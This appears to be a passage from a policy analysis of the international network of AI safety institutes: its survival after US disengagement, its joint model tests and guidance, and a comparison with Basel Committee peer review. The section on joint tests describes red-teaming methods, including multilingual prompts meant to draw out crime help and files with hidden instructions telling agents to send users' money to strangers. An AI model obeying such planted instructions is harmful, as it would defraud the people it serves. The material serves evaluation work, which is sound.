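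| What a leading member supplies | United States in 2024 | In 2025 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Held it | Britain took over as coordinator in December | An ordinary member |
| Convening | Hosted the Network's launch | Launched Pax Silica; signed technology agreements with three members | Expanded Pax Silica; led the Kyoto Vision |
| Money | $3.8 million pledged through USAID; $10 million a year for its own institute | Cancelled most of USAID's programmes | $10 million a year for its own centre |
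| Technical staff | Around a dozen; helped lead the first joint test | New tasks, many about foreign rivals | No permanent director since July; no longer publishing evaluations |
| Jurisdiction over companies | Most of the leading ones; they shared information voluntarily | The same companies; still voluntary | The same companies; still voluntary, with new tests for hacking ability |

A change of policy could remove everything in the table except jurisdiction. American companies were still building most of the best models in 2026, and Kratsios said in New Delhi that four of them planned to spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure that year. The other members could therefore still want US cooperation more than any other country's, even if the United States loses interest in the Network.

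### Reorientation, disengagement or withdrawal

A member that changes its mind about a group can leave (withdrawal), stay but contribute little (disengagement), or stay and try to get something different out of the group (reorientation). The United States was still a member in December 2026, though someone reading only the speeches might conclude that it had withdrawn.

Continued US membership is weak evidence that the administration chose to stay deliberately. The administration does leave international bodies when it wants to. Brookings noted that it had withdrawn from several, and American bank supervisors left a network on climate risk in early 2025. But membership costs and requires almost nothing, so a government might stay simply because nobody senior had thought about leaving.

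Disengagement best describes the US role in the Network from January to May 2025, though the evidence is thin. The old policy had ended and the new one was not ready, so American officials had little authority to propose anything. Reorientation would have required the administration to ask the Network to do something different, and it had not yet done so.

"Reorientation" better describes the period from June 2025 until about the spring of 2026. By then the Commerce Department had told the centre what to seek abroad, and the technology agreements gave it work to do with British, Japanese and Korean colleagues. The Network's new name, which dropped the word "safety", also fitted American policy much better. The United States still did not support the Network's research agenda on synthetic content, a subject close to the "censorship" Lutnick had complained about.

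Since the summer of 2026 the United States has looked disengaged again. The centre doesn't publish its evaluations and has no permanent director, so it can't do much to steer an international group, whatever its instructions. The cause may be neglect more than policy. The administration never announced that it wanted less from the centre, and its interest in testing models for hacking ability was growing at the time. If it gave the centre a permanent director and a larger budget, it could resume pursuing its own aims in the Network quite quickly. In March 2026 Brookings wrote that the centre "still convenes" the Network, although Britain had already taken over as coordinator. The mistake suggests that people still thought of the Network as an American project.

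If the United States has reoriented, it still contributes expertise but wants concessions from the other members in return, for example on which risks the Network studies. If it has disengaged, it contributes little and asks for little, so the other members are freer to set the agenda but have less expertise to draw on.

### Whether a network can outlast its leader's interest

There is a respectable argument that the Network should not be able to survive this. It goes back to the economic historian Charles Kindleberger, who argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that the slump of the 1930s was so deep and so long because no country was both able and willing to stabilise the world economy. Britain was no longer able to and the United States was not yet willing. Scholars of international relations turned this into a general theory, hegemonic stability theory, which holds that cooperation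 between states depends on one dominant state to provide it. Applied to the Network, the argument runs as follows:

1. The Network cannot do useful work without a chair, meetings, money, technical staff and access to AI companies.
2. The United States supplied most of these, and the other members cannot replace it.
3. The United States supplies them only as long as it wants what the Network is for.
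4. It no longer wants that.
5. Governments will not keep sending people to a group that does no useful work.
6. So the Network will close or turn into an empty shell.

The list of what the Network needs is reasonable, but the Network needs only a little of each item. It never had a secretariat or a budget to lose, and a few institutes can develop a test together by video call if each contributes some staff time.

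The claim that nobody can replace the United States is the weakest part of the argument. Britain had a bigger institute from the beginning and took over coordination. The missing American money was for research on synthetic content, and the other members published their agenda on that subject anyway. The claim looks strong only on access to companies.

The United States can also contribute to the Network without sharing its purpose. The US centre tests models for dangerous abilities because the US government wants to know about them, and if it publishes a good method, every other institute can use it. The halt in publication was damaging because it cut off a benefit that the other institutes had been getting without needing American goodwill towards the Network.

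Washington still supports part of the Network's purpose. It wants better ways of measuring what models can do, and the Network's name now refers to this work. It has no interest in a common global approach to AI safety and might oppose one. This partial interest doesn't fit the argument, which is based on the assumption that a leader's interest is either present or absent.

Robert Keohane disputed the general theory in *After Hegemony* (1984). He accepted that American power had helped to create the main economic institutions after the Second World War, but argued that states could go on cooperating through them after that power had declined, as long as they still shared interests. Institutions make agreements easier to reach because governments that meet regularly know whom to call, learn what the others are doing, and don't have to negotiate every question from scratch. They also have a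 reputation to protect, because a government that breaks its word on one issue will find its partners more cautious on the next. Since institutions are hard to build, members have a reason to keep an imperfect one instead of starting again.

One of Keohane's cases was the International Energy Agency, which oil-importing countries set up in 1974. When the Iranian revolution disrupted oil supplies in 1979, the agency did little to stop its members from bidding against one another. It did better when war between Iran and Iraq disrupted supplies again in 1980, encouraging governments and companies to use their stocks instead of buying in a panic. High stocks also made the second disruption easier to handle, so the improvement was not entirely due to the agency.

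Keohane's argument offers less support for the Network's durability than it might seem to. He was writing about a leader that had grown weaker relative to its allies but still broadly shared their goals. The United States in 2025 was as powerful in AI as ever, but its goals had changed. The institutions he studied also had years of rules and habits behind them, while the Network was two months old when Trump took office, so its members had little to lose by letting it lapse. Reputation did little to restrain Washington either, because the mission statement was too vague for anyone to show that Washington had broken its word.

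In *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985), Duncan Snidal questioned the assumption that only a single dominant state will pay for something that benefits everyone. If a few states each gain enough, they can share the cost and let the rest benefit for free.

Suppose that a common method for testing AI agents costs $10 million to develop and is worth $3 million to each of the Network's ten members. No member will develop it alone. But if four members share the cost, each pays $2.5 million and gains $500,000, even if the other six pay nothing. Three members would each have to pay about $3.3 million, more than the method is worth to them. The method therefore needs at least four willing members, and the United States need not be one of them. A group of exactly four may even be more stable than a group of five, because each of the four knows that the project will collapse if it stops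 paying, while any member of a group of five can stop and expect the others to continue.

On this view, a leader's departure can make the other members more active. While a rich member is paying, the rest have good reason to hold back. Once it stops, they have to decide whether they want the network enough to pay for it themselves. Britain's decision to take on coordination fits this view, although Britain was already doing much of the work and may have wanted the role anyway.

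Snidal also pointed out that a dominant state need not be generous and can use its power to make others contribute to what it wants. The United States leads this way in its action plan, which threatens tariffs against allies who undercut American export controls. It is therefore still leading the other members, but in a different direction, and their best officials may be spending their time on Pax Silica or the next technology agreement instead of the Network.

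His argument works well for test methods, software and research, which any small group of members can produce if they are willing to pay, but badly for access to unreleased American models. That access depends on the companies and on what Washington will tolerate, so four institutes can't get it by sharing the cost. A company may choose to deal directly with the British institute, but it can stop whenever it likes. The EU is in a stronger position because American companies that sell there have to follow its rules. But using those rules to get information from American companies is the sort of thing Vance said in Paris that the United States would not accept.

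## Survival, activity and mandate: the network's record since its launch

The US government lost interest in the Network's original purpose within months, yet the Network still had all ten members in July 2026. Whether that makes it durable depends on what people want from it. It has survived if it still exists and has kept its members. It is active if it still meets and produces work. It has kept its mandate if that work is still what the founders set it up to do. A network could survive and become more active after changing its purpose, but it would be of little use to members who joined for the original one.

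### How international organisations die

Governments abandon international organisations fairly often. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *Death of international organizations* (2020) found that more than a third of those set up since 1815 no longer exist.

Many international organisations keep operating but make little progress. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, called these "zombies" and studied 70 economic organisations to see how common they were. Gray counted an organisation as dead in any year when the standard yearbook omitted it or listed it as inactive. Because all 70 aimed to promote trade, Gray judged the rest by whether their members traded as much as a gravity model predicted. Such a model predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies, the distance between them and a few other facts, such as whether they share a language. If an organisation's members traded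 less than predicted, Gray counted it as a zombie. About 52% of the organisations were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead.

This is a rough measure, because trade can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the organisation. It also misses organisations that have taken on other work. The Economic Community of West African States did little to free up trade, but it turned to security in 1990 and now has what many people consider Africa's most effective peacekeeping system. A new name is weak evidence that an organisation has made such a change. Gray notes that zombie organisations are often renamed to try to revive them, and that cooperation in Central Asia went through five name changes in about 20 years.

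In *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, Gray (2026) proposed comparing an organisation's meetings and output with its own past. If both hold steady or grow, the organisation is alive. If meetings continue but output dwindles, it is stagnating. New kinds of output suggest it is changing, and a lasting fall in both meetings and output means it is declining.

A stagnant organisation can still be useful to its members. The United States created the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation in 1948 to coordinate the Marshall Plan, its aid programme for rebuilding Europe. As the money ran out in the 1950s, the members kept meeting but achieved less. Because they still had somewhere to meet, they could negotiate a new purpose, and in 1961 they turned the organisation into the OECD, which took up work such as collecting data and reviewing countries' policies.

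In *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, Debre and Dijkstra (2020) tested what predicted the death of organisations, using a sample of 150 from 1815 to 2014. The only significant predictor was the size of the secretariat. Organisations with large staffs were less likely to die, while wars between members, economic crises and domestic politics did not predict death. Staff can resist attempts to close an organisation, but a large staff may also be a sign that powerful governments already valued it, and Debre and Dijkstra did not try to settle which explanation is right. Flexible rules made no difference, which surprised them and led them to question how long informal networks would last. Organisations with weak institutions, or whose members wanted different things, were more likely to be replaced by a successor.

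These findings are not encouraging for the Network, which has no staff, very loose rules and a leading member whose aims have changed since the start. But they come from studies of formal organisations. When a formal organisation survives, some governments probably still care about it, because they have to keep paying for its secretariat. The Network costs its members almost nothing, so its activity and mandate are better evidence than its survival.

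The network might have survived even if the United States had left. Borzyskowski and Vabulas found in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* that some withdrawals hasten an organisation's end, but that the departure of a region's dominant state can also lead to reform or make the organisation more resilient.

### The joint tests

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the Network's first joint test, of Llama 3.1 405B, in October and November 2024. They gave the model three benchmarks, or standard sets of questions: school mathematics problems, a reading test in which some questions have no answer, and a test in 14 languages. They knew the mathematics and reading questions were already too easy to separate the best models, but they mainly wanted to learn how to test together.

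The American, British and Singaporean institutes' mathematics scores differed by more than five percentage points, although they had used the same model and similar methods. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), they compared their code and found that their software extracted the model's answers in different ways and set different limits on how long it could reason. Once they had fixed this, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the other two. On the reading test, the Americans reported a score of 82.7, Singapore 77.5 and Britain 73.3. The Americans had spent longer refining their instructions to the model and had asked it to reason step by step. The gap shows that how capable a model appears depends partly on the testers' effort, even when nobody makes a mistake.

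Singapore, Japan and Britain led the next test, which the Network published on 10 February 2025, three weeks after Trump returned to office. Its main purpose was to check whether models' safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. According to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), members translated more than 6,000 prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. They used the prompts to try to get two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, to help with violent and non-violent crimes, reveal private information, infringe intellectual property or disregard their instructions.

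Singapore ran the test in all ten languages, while Australia repeated it in Mandarin and Japan in Japanese. Another AI model marked the responses, and people who knew each language checked the marks. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, even in widely used languages such as Japanese and Mandarin. In Malay, Kiswahili and some other languages, models sometimes warned the user and then gave part of the harmful instructions.

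The AI marker was not reliable enough to replace human reviewers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that it disagreed with them more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages, and 18.9% of the time in Japanese.

In a separate part of the exercise, Britain tested Mistral Large on hacking tasks from a French benchmark and from Cybench, a public set of 40. Japan and Korea translated tasks to see whether the language affected the results. The United States contributed "input and analysis" to this part, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Vij and colleagues do not list the US centre among the institutes that tested the safeguards.

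In July 2025 the Network published a test of AI agents. Every member except the United States took part, and it was the largest test so far, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*. (Britain had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name that February.)

Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It gave two agents about 1,500 tasks across nine languages, with imitation tools so that they could do no real damage. Some tasks were openly criminal, while others were harmless requests that contained a trap, such as reading a file with hidden instructions to send the user's money to a stranger, or posting a batch of tweets, one of which included a password.

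*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that the better of two agents behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average and the other in about 23%. The best results in the previous test were about 99%. The comparison may exaggerate the danger, because the models and tasks were different and agents could also fail by refusing a harmless task or being unable to use the tools. Two AI models marked the agents' behaviour and disagreed with human reviewers about 23% and 28% of the time, usually because they were too lenient. In one task, the agent was asked to transfer money from stolen accounts, and the AI markers treated this as an innocent request.

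Britain led the work on hacking. The British, Australian and EU institutes ran two other models on Cybench and on Intercode, a set of 79 coding tasks, and varied the settings to see what affected the results. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process before it had to stop led to almost no extra successes. The agents ran into faults in the test environment on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, so their scores may understate what they can do. No Americans took part, but the institutes used a version of Cybench that the US centre had built and made public.

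Adan and colleagues went through the published reports to find out what each institute had done:

| Member | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Led | Gave input | No part |
| United Kingdom | Led | Led | Led |
| Singapore | Led | Led | Led |
| Japan | Not recorded | Led | Contributed |
| Australia | Not recorded | Ran tests | Ran tests |
| France | Not recorded | Contributed | Ran tests |
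| South Korea | Not recorded | Contributed | Ran tests |
| European Union | Not recorded | Contributed | Ran tests |
| Canada | Not recorded | Contributed | Contributed |
| Kenya | Not recorded | Contributed | Contributed |

The number of institutes that ran models themselves rose from three to four to six while the American role shrank. This fits Snidal's argument that other members may do more when a leader does less. But the evidence is only modest, because several institutes were new in 2024 and would probably have done more anyway as they hired staff. The report on the 2024 test also names only the three leaders, so other institutes may have done more than it records.

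The Network now depends heavily on Britain and Singapore, which have led every test. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud and phishing for the agent test, but Singapore ran them, and there is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three tests. If Britain or Singapore lost interest, Japan would be the only other member, apart from the United States, with experience of leading a test.

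Adan and colleagues found no further joint tests published by the Network as of October 2026. Singapore and Korea, however, followed up the agent test together in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). They had noticed that agents could mishandle sensitive information even when nobody was trying to trick them, so they tested agents for this on 12 routine tasks, such as setting up a new employee.

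### From joint tests to written guidance

Members met in San Diego in December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. They confirmed the Network's new name, and Britain became its coordinator. The US centre hosted the meeting, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). That gave Brookings some reason to write, three months later, that the centre still convened the Network.

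The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement from San Diego and five open questions, which the Network published on 13 February 2026. The points of agreement are hard to object to. For example, evaluators should know why they are running a test, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and indicate how uncertain the results are.

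One open question was whether evaluations should use "risk models", meaning theories of how whatever a test measures could lead to real harm. In November 2024 the same members had issued a joint statement on how to assess the risks of advanced AI. Fifteen months later, they had not agreed on whether a test needs to be connected to a risk at all. This is understandable, since some tests only measure how good a model is at something like mathematics. But people who thought of the Network mainly as a safety body would probably have settled the question.

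Members also had not settled what information evaluators should share, the question Thurnherr had examined a year earlier. They had yet to agree on what to prioritise when resources are short, how flexible a report template should be, and how to test a whole AI system instead of only the model inside it.

NIST published its own account on the same day. It said the US centre took part to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and would keep advocating for US interests in the Network. NIST also noted that much of the agreement matched the centre's existing work. This is the clearest evidence that the United States had reoriented, because a disengaged member would have had little reason to host a meeting or claim credit for its results.

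The Network planned to meet again at the New Delhi summit that month. In July, members gathered in Seoul during another large AI conference and completed their first guide to best practice. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also links to posts in which members answer some of the questions from February. Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, except about details that could help someone misuse a model, such as test questions on biological weapons. France's institute advised evaluators with little time or money to first ask which decision a test will inform and what result would change it. The EU's AI Office also wrote a post, according to the Canadian government's *What information should AI evaluators share?*. Members planned to work next on guidance for problems such as testing agents.

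### What the guide recommends

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for "third-party evaluators", such as firms that test models for businesses and governments. It covers tests that software can mark, often with the help of another AI model. An evaluator who followed it would work roughly like this:

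1. Decide what the test is for and define exactly what it should measure.
2. Choose an existing benchmark and read some of its questions. Check that it isn't too easy, and consider whether the model could have seen the answers during training.
3. Use two to five questions to explore how the model behaves, then around 70–80% of them to adjust prompts and settings.
4. Keep the remaining 20–30% for the final test, and don't look at them before then.
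5. Start with small trial runs, and keep complete logs of the questions, answers and settings.
6. If an AI model does the marking, compare a sample of its marks with human judgements.
7. Read transcripts for signs that the model cheated, for example by looking up answers online, or realised that someone was testing it.

Separating the questions in steps 3 and 4 matters because an evaluator can keep adjusting the prompts until the model does well on one set of questions. The score then exaggerates how well the model would do on new ones.

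Several of these recommendations address problems from the joint tests. Better records of settings would have made the different mathematics scores in 2024 easier to explain, and the 2025 tests showed why someone has to check the AI marker. The guide therefore sensibly continues the earlier work, though writing it probably took less effort than translating thousands of prompts.

It also relies heavily on a draft by the US centre, NIST AI 800-2, which covers much of the same ground. The Network took three principles for designing tests from the draft: results should be comparable, tests should resemble real use where practical, and evaluators should control costs. At most stages readers can turn to the American document for more detail. The Network's own contribution was to adapt this material for outside evaluators and to give more advice on elicitation, which means finding the prompts and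 settings that bring out what a model can do. It drew on British work for this, and also recommends British and Singaporean testing software.

The Commerce Department wanted the United States to dominate international AI standards, and the guide was a modest success by that measure. The centre got ten governments to build on its draft, although it had not taken part in the Network's largest test.

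The guide leaves out much of what AI safety institutes were set up to do. It doesn't cover attempts to get past a model's safeguards, studies of how much a model would help an attacker, or tests of how a model is inclined to behave. It also excludes agents, although many of its recommendations apply to them. Members may cover these subjects later, and it was reasonable to begin with the tests that new evaluators are most likely to run. But no member promised to follow the guide in its own work, so members had no new commitments to hold one another to.

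### Whether the United States withdrew

Rost wrote in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (April 2026) that the Network had "frayed as the United States withdrew from joint testing commitments" and that its coordinating function was "increasingly nominal". Both remarks are from a short assessment of the British institute, and Rost doesn't say when the United States withdrew or which commitments it had made.

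The American role in joint testing had shrunk, as Rost said. But the mission statement had not promised any joint tests, so the United States was not withdrawing from a commitment.

The US centre's absence from one test is also weak evidence that it decided to stop testing with the others. It received its new instructions in June 2025, a month before the Network published the agent test, so most of the work probably took place while American policy was still unsettled. The Network has published no joint test since, so it is hard to know whether the US centre would have joined the next one.

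The United States had not left the Network. The UK government listed it as a member in December 2025, as did the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026. NIST's February 2026 statement is better evidence because it came from the US government and gave reasons for taking part.

In calling the Network "increasingly nominal", Rost was in effect claiming that it was becoming a zombie. The Network passes the easier half of Gray's original test, which requires at least one meeting a year, but its output is harder to judge. Judged by joint tests alone, it has been stagnating since July 2025. Under Gray's later scheme, however, new kinds of output combined with regular meetings are a sign of change, and the Network has moved from testing models to writing guidance. In February 2026 Britain said it would lead work on more detailed guidance later that year, and members finished the guide by July. Rost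 wrote before the guide came out. "Nominal" seems too harsh for a group that can still produce one, but it would fit better if another year passed without a joint test or a guide to a harder subject.

### What the new name meant

The network dropped the word "safety" from its name in December 2025. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) reported the omission. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* described a change of mandate as well as name. The UK government attributed the change to "long-term priorities and pace of AI development" and didn't mention the United States.

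One interpretation is that the other members dropped "safety" from the Network's name to keep the United States in. The new name suited the US administration, which had removed the word from its own institute's name six months earlier, and members confirmed it at a meeting that the US centre hosted. Several other members apparently still liked the word. Singapore, Korea and Canada had kept it in their institutes' names, and the Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) credits the country's contribution to the Australian AI Safety Institute. It would be odd for all of them to drop it from the Network's name for reasons of their own.

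A less flattering interpretation is that the members were losing interest in safety on their own, and American policy gave them a convenient occasion to say so. Britain renamed its institute ten months before San Diego, so it may not have needed persuading. The guide's omissions also fit this interpretation.

The network's name changed more than its work did. In 2024, members were already describing their first joint test as an exercise in method that wasn't designed to produce new findings about safety. The phrase "Measurement, evaluation and science" in the new name fairly describes most of what they had done since then.

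Records of the discussions before San Diego would help to decide between these interpretations, especially if they showed who proposed the name, whether anyone objected and whether the Americans had threatened to leave. Members' later behaviour would help too. If they gave up the word "safety" to keep the Americans in, those who still cared about safety should continue that work at home or in smaller groups, as Singapore and Korea did with their study of leaks, and bring it back to the Network if the United States changes its position or leaves. If members were retreating from safety work, it should shrink in their own institutes too, and the Network should keep putting off guidance on safeguards and dangerous capabilities even when the Americans have no objection.

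The first interpretation seems somewhat more likely for the members that kept using the word "safety" at home, and the second for Britain. If members did give something up, it is unclear how much they got in return. The United States hosted a meeting and supplied a useful draft, but by autumn 2026 its centre had stopped publishing its evaluations.

It would also mean that anchoring had worked in reverse. The other members would have kept the United States as the Network's leading member by changing the group's purpose to suit it, instead of holding it to what it had promised in San Francisco.

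The Network's record up to the Seoul meeting shows much more change in its mandate than in its membership:

| Year | Met | Published | Members lost or gained | Mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | San Francisco (November) | Mission statement; joint statement on risk assessment; first joint test | Ten founders | AI safety, through research, testing, guidance and inclusion |
| 2025 | San Diego (December) | Joint tests on languages and hacking (February) and on agents (July); research agenda on synthetic content | None | AI safety until December, then measurement and evaluation |
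| 2026, to July | Seoul (July) | Eight points of agreement and five open questions (February); first best-practice guide (July) | None | Measurement and evaluation of advanced AI |

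## Peer ties: how the Basel Committee holds supervisors to standards it cannot enforce

The Network may have kept its leading member by changing its own purpose. Like the Network, the Basel Committee has no legal power over its members, but it publishes reports on which of them have departed from its standards, and members often change their rules before such a report comes out. Ties between bank supervisors partly explain this. But investors and foreign licensing authorities also put pressure on banks and their supervisors, so the influence of peers is easy to overstate.

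### What a peer tie is

A peer tie is an ongoing relationship through which officials who do the same job in different countries inform, judge and influence one another. For example, the heads of banking supervision in Canada and Sweden meet in the Basel Committee several times a year, their staff work together on its standards, and either agency may have to help grade the other's rules.

A treaty, unlike a Basel standard, binds the state even if the officials concerned never meet. Sweden might bring a legal claim against Canada over a broken trade treaty. It can't do so over a Basel standard, but Swedish officials can ask awkward questions about it at the next meeting.

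A peer tie goes with the post, so it lasts even when officials change jobs and their friendships end or fade. If two heads of supervision retired tomorrow, their successors would have the same seats on the Committee and the same reasons to deal with each other, even if they had never met. Friendship still helps, since people tend to be more candid with someone they know and like.

Market pressure comes from people outside bank supervision. An investor who refuses to buy a bank's bonds until it has more capital cares about getting repaid, and may not know what the bank's supervisor promised in Basel. If investors would have forced the bank to hold that capital anyway, pressure from other supervisors made no difference to how much it held.

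### Meetings, drafting and the governors

The Committee started with modest aims, which Charles Goodhart describes in *The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision: A History of the Early Years* (2011), drawing on the Committee's archives. Its first chairman, George Blunden of the Bank of England, thought members should learn from one another. He did not want to harmonise their national systems, an aim he considered far-fetched. The Committee's first major agreement, the Concordat of 1975, dealt mostly with who should supervise banks' foreign offices. The common capital standard came 13 years later.

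This early work gave supervisors access to information they could lose. A British supervisor can't judge whether a London bank is sound without knowing what its New York branch is doing, and American supervisors are in a better position to find out. If the British supervisor ignores their agreement, the Americans may be slower to answer its next question. The threat of withholding information is like the threat of higher tariffs in Downs and colleagues' model, but it is weak because withholding information about a failing bank would hurt both countries.

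Most of the contact happens below the level of Committee meetings. Under the Committee's charter, senior staff from member agencies sit in permanent groups, and experts below them do the technical work. Most of the secretariat's professional staff are on temporary loan from members, so supervisors regularly return home with experience of working on the standards.

The Committee's drafting process also ties members to its standards. Decisions need consensus, and each representative should have the authority to commit their institution, so a supervisor who later ignores a standard can't claim that other countries imposed it.

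The Basel Committee decides by consensus, so a member can hold out for softer wording or an exemption. Some Basel standards give countries a choice of approaches, and reviewers don't mark a country down for choosing any approach the standard allows. Banks can also comment, because the Committee must consult the public on every draft standard, normally for 90 days. Members may therefore have a good compliance record partly because they agreed to easier standards.

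A group of central bank governors and heads of supervision oversees the Committee. It endorses the Committee's major decisions, sets its general direction and appoints its chair. A supervisor who wants to drop a standard may therefore have to justify the change to a boss who approved the standard, and the boss may have to justify it to the other governors. This probably makes it harder for an agency to drop a standard quietly.

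These officials can commit only their own agencies. A head of supervision can promise to propose a rule but can't promise how a parliament will vote.

### Why numbers help

Suppose a bank has lent 1 billion to businesses. With a risk weight of 100% and a minimum of 8%, it needs this much capital:

1,000 million × 100% × 8% = 80 million

Now suppose its supervisor wants to help local businesses borrow, and halves the weight:

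1,000 million × 50% × 8% = 40 million

The loans are as risky as before, but the bank can now pay 40 million to its shareholders or make another 1 billion of the same loans. Reviewers can see that the national rule sets the weight at 50% where the standard sets it at 100%, and they can work out the consequences without knowing why the supervisor did this. If the bank has exactly 40 million of capital, it reports a ratio of 8%, when the agreed weight would give 4%.

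They could also estimate what the change is worth to the bank. If shareholders expect to earn 10% a year and the bank can borrow at 4%, replacing 40 million of capital with debt saves about 2.4 million a year before tax. The bank could use that saving, equal to 0.24% of the loans, to undercut a foreign rival whose supervisor had kept to the standard.

How much this matters depends on the rest of the bank's business. Suppose the bank is much larger, with capital of 1 billion and risk-weighted assets of 10 billion, including these loans, so its ratio is 10%. Halving the weight on the loans reduces its risk-weighted assets to 9.5 billion and raises the ratio to about 10.5%. Basel reviewers make this kind of calculation for real banks, and they treat a deviation more seriously the more it changes the banks' ratios.

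Some standards are harder to check. Large banks may use their own models to estimate some risks, so two banks can follow the same rule and give similar loans very different weights. Rules about how a bank should manage its models have no obvious effect on its ratio, so reviewers have to use their judgement. Still, a supervisor who has promised 8% has much less room for argument than an AI safety institute that has promised to share results "as appropriate".

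### How members review one another

For its first 37 years, the Committee didn't formally check whether members had done what they agreed to do. Das and Byres (2024), in *Basel Committee at 50*, write that the Committee left implementation to each country and assessment to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. After the 2008 financial crisis, many people doubted that banks' capital ratios were meaningful. In 2012 the Committee set up the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP), in which members review one another's rules and publish the results.

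The current procedure takes about a year, according to the Basel Committee's *RCAP Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025):

1. The country's authorities compare their own rules with the Basel standard and send in the results.
2. The Committee's Secretary General chooses a team leader, usually someone who sits on the Committee or is of similar rank. The secretariat then picks experts from other members' agencies, typically six for a review of risk-weighted assets.
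3. The team leader and the authorities agree on the scope, the timetable and a sample of banks, which should normally hold at least 60% of the assets of the banks that the standard covers.
4. The experts go through the rules line by line, with two people on each part. They list the deviations and estimate how much each one changes the sample banks' ratios.
5. The authorities see a draft with provisional grades. They can still amend their rules until a cut-off date, about two and a half months before publication.
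6. A separate team of three or four people checks whether the grades are in proportion to the findings.
7. The Committee approves the report by consensus. The country under review can comment but takes no part in the decision, and if the others can't agree, the report records the minority's views in a footnote.
8. The Committee publishes the report, with the country's response.

The fifth step gives the authorities a strong incentive to act, because they know before the public does what grade they are about to get and which amendments would improve it. The seventh step matters because a member can't block its own bad grade, even if it can block a standard.

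Reviewers grade each part of the rules and then the whole. In 2014 they assessed the United States and the European Union, with these results:

| Grade | Current meaning: combined effect on financial stability or fair competition between banks | US components | EU components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | None | 7 | 8 |
| Largely compliant | Limited | 4 | 4 |
| Partially non-compliant ("materially non-compliant" until 2025) | Significant | 2 | 1 |
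| Non-compliant | Severe, or the country has not adopted the standard | 0 | 1 |
| **Overall grade** | | Largely compliant | Materially non-compliant |

A country can't make up for a weak rule by being stricter elsewhere. Under the current guidance, the overall grade should normally be no more than one step above the lowest component grade, and both 2014 results fit this.

A country can't avoid a bad grade by delaying its rules. In the current round of reviews of risk-weighted assets, the Committee is to publish on its website a temporary grade of non-compliant for any member that has not published all its final rules by 1 January 2028.

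The procedure has two large gaps. First, reviewers read the rules but don't check whether banks obey them or supervisors enforce them, so a country with excellent rules and timid supervisors could get the top grade. Second, after the report comes out, the authorities have to report back only if they change their regulations, so they can leave a deviation in place and say nothing about it until a later team asks.

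By December 2016, teams of foreign supervisors had reviewed the capital rules of every member. Investment Executive, a Canadian trade publication, reported that they had found more than 1,000 deviations and that members had corrected most of them during the reviews. This is some of the best evidence that peers can get members to keep their promises, because many of these rules had not complied until the reviewers arrived.

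The count is limited as evidence because it treats a missing sentence about record-keeping the same as a rule that halves a bank's capital. Some members may also have already planned the amendments and only brought them forward. Das and Byres note that some countries resisted parts of the standards because of national interests, and that others found the reviews too mechanical. They still think the programme has worked well, though Byres is a former Secretary General of the Committee and so not a neutral judge.

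Some authorities care about their grades. In 2016, after Indonesia's capital rules received the second-highest grade, the country's financial regulator, OJK, issued a press release titled *Basel Committee Finds Indonesia Has Excellent Banking Regulations*.

### What the United States and the European Union did with their grades

Mark Branson, the head of Switzerland's financial regulator, led the review of the United States. Five of his seven experts came from the European Commission or from countries then in the EU, whose own rules were under review at the same time. The EU still got a worse grade than the United States, so there is no obvious sign that the Europeans used the American review to their own advantage.

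The American authorities changed some of their rules while the Basel Committee was reviewing them. Large banks may use their own models to estimate how likely borrowers are to default, and the American rules for such models left out many of Basel's detailed requirements. On 18 November 2014, less than three weeks before the Committee's report came out, the US agencies proposed amendments to add some of these requirements. The Committee had extended the review's cut-off date so that the reviewers could take the proposal into account. Without the proposal, the grade for this component would have been lower, according to the Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Assessment of Basel III regulations* (2014).

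In their response, the US agencies wrote that they had made the proposal partly "to further promote the Basel framework's international implementation", which is consistent with peer pressure. The treatment of the proposal was generous, though, because only final rules count under the current procedure. The amendments may also have changed less than they seem to, because American examiners were already using non-public internal documents to check several of the missing requirements.

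The agencies issued the final rule in July 2015, as promised. Among other things, it bars banks with several rating systems from assigning borrowers to whichever one gives the lowest capital requirement. However, the agencies' own follow-up report, part of the Basel Committee's *RCAP jurisdictional assessments*, lists no change by the end of 2018 to either of the two components with the worst grade.

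One of these was securitisation, in which banks bundle loans and sell claims on the income from them. The Basel standard set risk weights using credit agencies' ratings. After the crisis, Congress had forbidden US banking regulators to rely on such ratings, so the regulators used a formula instead. For some large banks, the formula gave materially lower risk-weighted assets than the standard did. The regulators replied that their formula was tougher on average and that the Committee was itself moving towards a similar approach. They had a point, and in any case they couldn't have adopted the standard as written without a change in the law.

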